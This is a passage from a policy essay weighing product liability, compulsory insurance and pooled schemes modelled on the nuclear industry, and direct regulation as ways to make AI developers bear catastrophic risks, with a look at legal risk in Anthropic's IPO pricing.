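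The threat of a $75 million award might also lead developers to hide near misses or settle them quietly. The remedy works only if a smaller failure comes first. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for three changes to liability law to hold companies responsible for what their systems do and for catastrophic risks.

### Compulsory insurance and shared pools

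Another remedy is to make developers buy insurance, as most states do with drivers. In the example of the $1 trillion disaster, full cover would cost at least $3 billion a year without the safety testing and $1 billion with it. The developer would save $2 billion in premiums by spending $1 billion on testing, so it would test. But this works only if the insurer can check that the testing took place. Otherwise, it has to charge careful and careless developers the same premium.

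Insurers that cover several AI developers might also improve safety by paying for research that none of the developers would fund alone. LawAI compares them to a fire insurer that covers a whole neighbourhood. A homeowner who fireproofs a house gets only part of the benefit, because the neighbours become safer too, while the insurer gains from all of it.

The main obstacle to requiring insurance is that insurers can't supply enough of it. A law that required $1 trillion of cover would amount to a ban because nobody could sell that much, while a $1 billion requirement would help the victims of ordinary accidents but do very little about catastrophes.

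The nuclear industry has had a different system since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each large American reactor must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every reactor contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law caps liability at that total and leaves Congress to decide how to handle any further loss. Insurers paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and no accident has yet required contributions from the other reactor owners.

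Sharing the cost gives each operator a reason to watch the others, and within months of the Three Mile Island accident the industry set up a joint body to inspect plants. But the cost is divided among about 95 reactors, and there are far fewer leading AI developers. Five developers would each owe $3.2 billion to raise $16 billion, which most of them could afford, but $200 billion to raise $1 trillion.

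Critics call the liability cap a subsidy because the operators don't pay for the worst accidents they could cause. A cap for AI would have the same fault, and could make the judgment-proof problem worse when the developer is rich. If Anthropic could lose at most $16 billion in court, it would have less reason to prevent a $1 trillion disaster than it has now. The case for a cap is stronger if the alternative is that victims get nothing, or if developers accept strict safety inspections in return.

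Congress used another approach after insurers began excluding terrorism in 2001. A 2002 law requires them to offer terrorism cover, and the government shares the cost of large attacks. A similar law could lead insurers to cover AI again, but it would use taxpayers' money to cover part of developers' losses and might not make anyone safer.

### Whether lawsuits can replace regulation

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development and for an antitrust waiver to discuss it with competitors. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, replied that the companies could slow down on their own. "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability," he wrote (Talking Points Memo, *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*). He also accused them of wanting the waiver "so you can form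 a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

In a Bloomberg interview that 凤凰网科技 summarised, Sacks agreed with Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that AI companies should face product liability for unsafe models. He also accepted some transparency and audit standards, provided the auditors were truly independent.

There is a good case for relying on liability. A developer usually knows more about its models than an agency does, and the threat of a suit can make it use that knowledge without anyone having to write a rule first. Another reason, which Senator Josh Hawley raised at a 2023 hearing, is that companies often end up controlling the agencies meant to regulate them. Kessler (2026), in *The Real AI Fear*, offers an example from cars. BMW and Mercedes had permission in Germany for systems that let drivers take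 their eyes off the road, but paused them this year. Kessler is convinced that they feared being liable for crashes. The carmakers cited costs, so the example is suggestive at best.

Sacks also has a point about approval "superseding" liability, but whether it does depends on how Congress writes the law. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that federal approval of a high-risk medical device blocks most state injury claims over its design. A year later, it let a patient sue over a drug's warnings even though the federal drug agency had approved them. Congress could therefore create an approval process for AI that leaves injured people's claims intact, if it said so clearly.

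In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) replied that aviation has and needs both liability and regulation. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, had told Hawley in 2023 that lawsuits could take a decade or more. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, pointed out that cars, planes, drugs and finance all combine government standards with liability for harm. The investor Mark Cuban asked who could be trusted to adapt the law to AI, since liability needs rules too. Marcus says Hawley now supports both liability and regulation.

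Constantin presents the European Union as having also chosen liability, because its strict liability rules for software start on December 9. But the EU also regulates AI directly through its AI Act, so its example supports Marcus's argument better than Sacks's.

The judgment-proof problem, that a company can't pay more than it is worth, is the best argument against relying on liability alone. Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works well when companies know more about the risks than regulators do and can pay for the harm they cause, and that regulation works better when they can't pay or when victims are unlikely to sue. By that test, lawsuits suit the claims over suicides, defamation and misleading advertising, which a large developer can afford to pay. They are a poor way to prevent a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, because harm beyond that amount doesn't increase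 what the company can lose.

### Legal risk in share prices

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share as of November 17. Buyers paid $83 despite the company's warnings, but that price doesn't show how much they deducted for the risk of lawsuits.

The deduction for legal risk would be hard to see in the share price. The $44 billion in the high case for individual injuries is about 3% of Anthropic's value at the IPO, or $2.40 a share. On the first day of trading, the price reached $114.99, then fell to about $95 by mid-afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A $20 swing, driven largely by different guesses about future profits, would hide a legal deduction several times larger than $2.40.

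A better method is to watch how a company's share price moves when a court rules or the company settles, as Meta's did in August. OpenAI, which faces the most injury suits, has no listed shares. SpaceX is listed, but its share price also reflects its rocket and satellite businesses, so the effect of a court loss over Grok could easily go unnoticed.

Insurance prices are more direct evidence, because insurers lose money if they underestimate legal losses. Sellers reports that Anthropic disclosed rising costs for directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance. Since these policies mainly cover suits by shareholders and claims against managers, the increase is better evidence of the risk of a false prospectus than of the risk of injuries to users. Part of the increase probably also reflects the company's size and its move to the stock market. The clearest evidence of the risk from injuries is that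 many insurers have asked not to cover AI at all.
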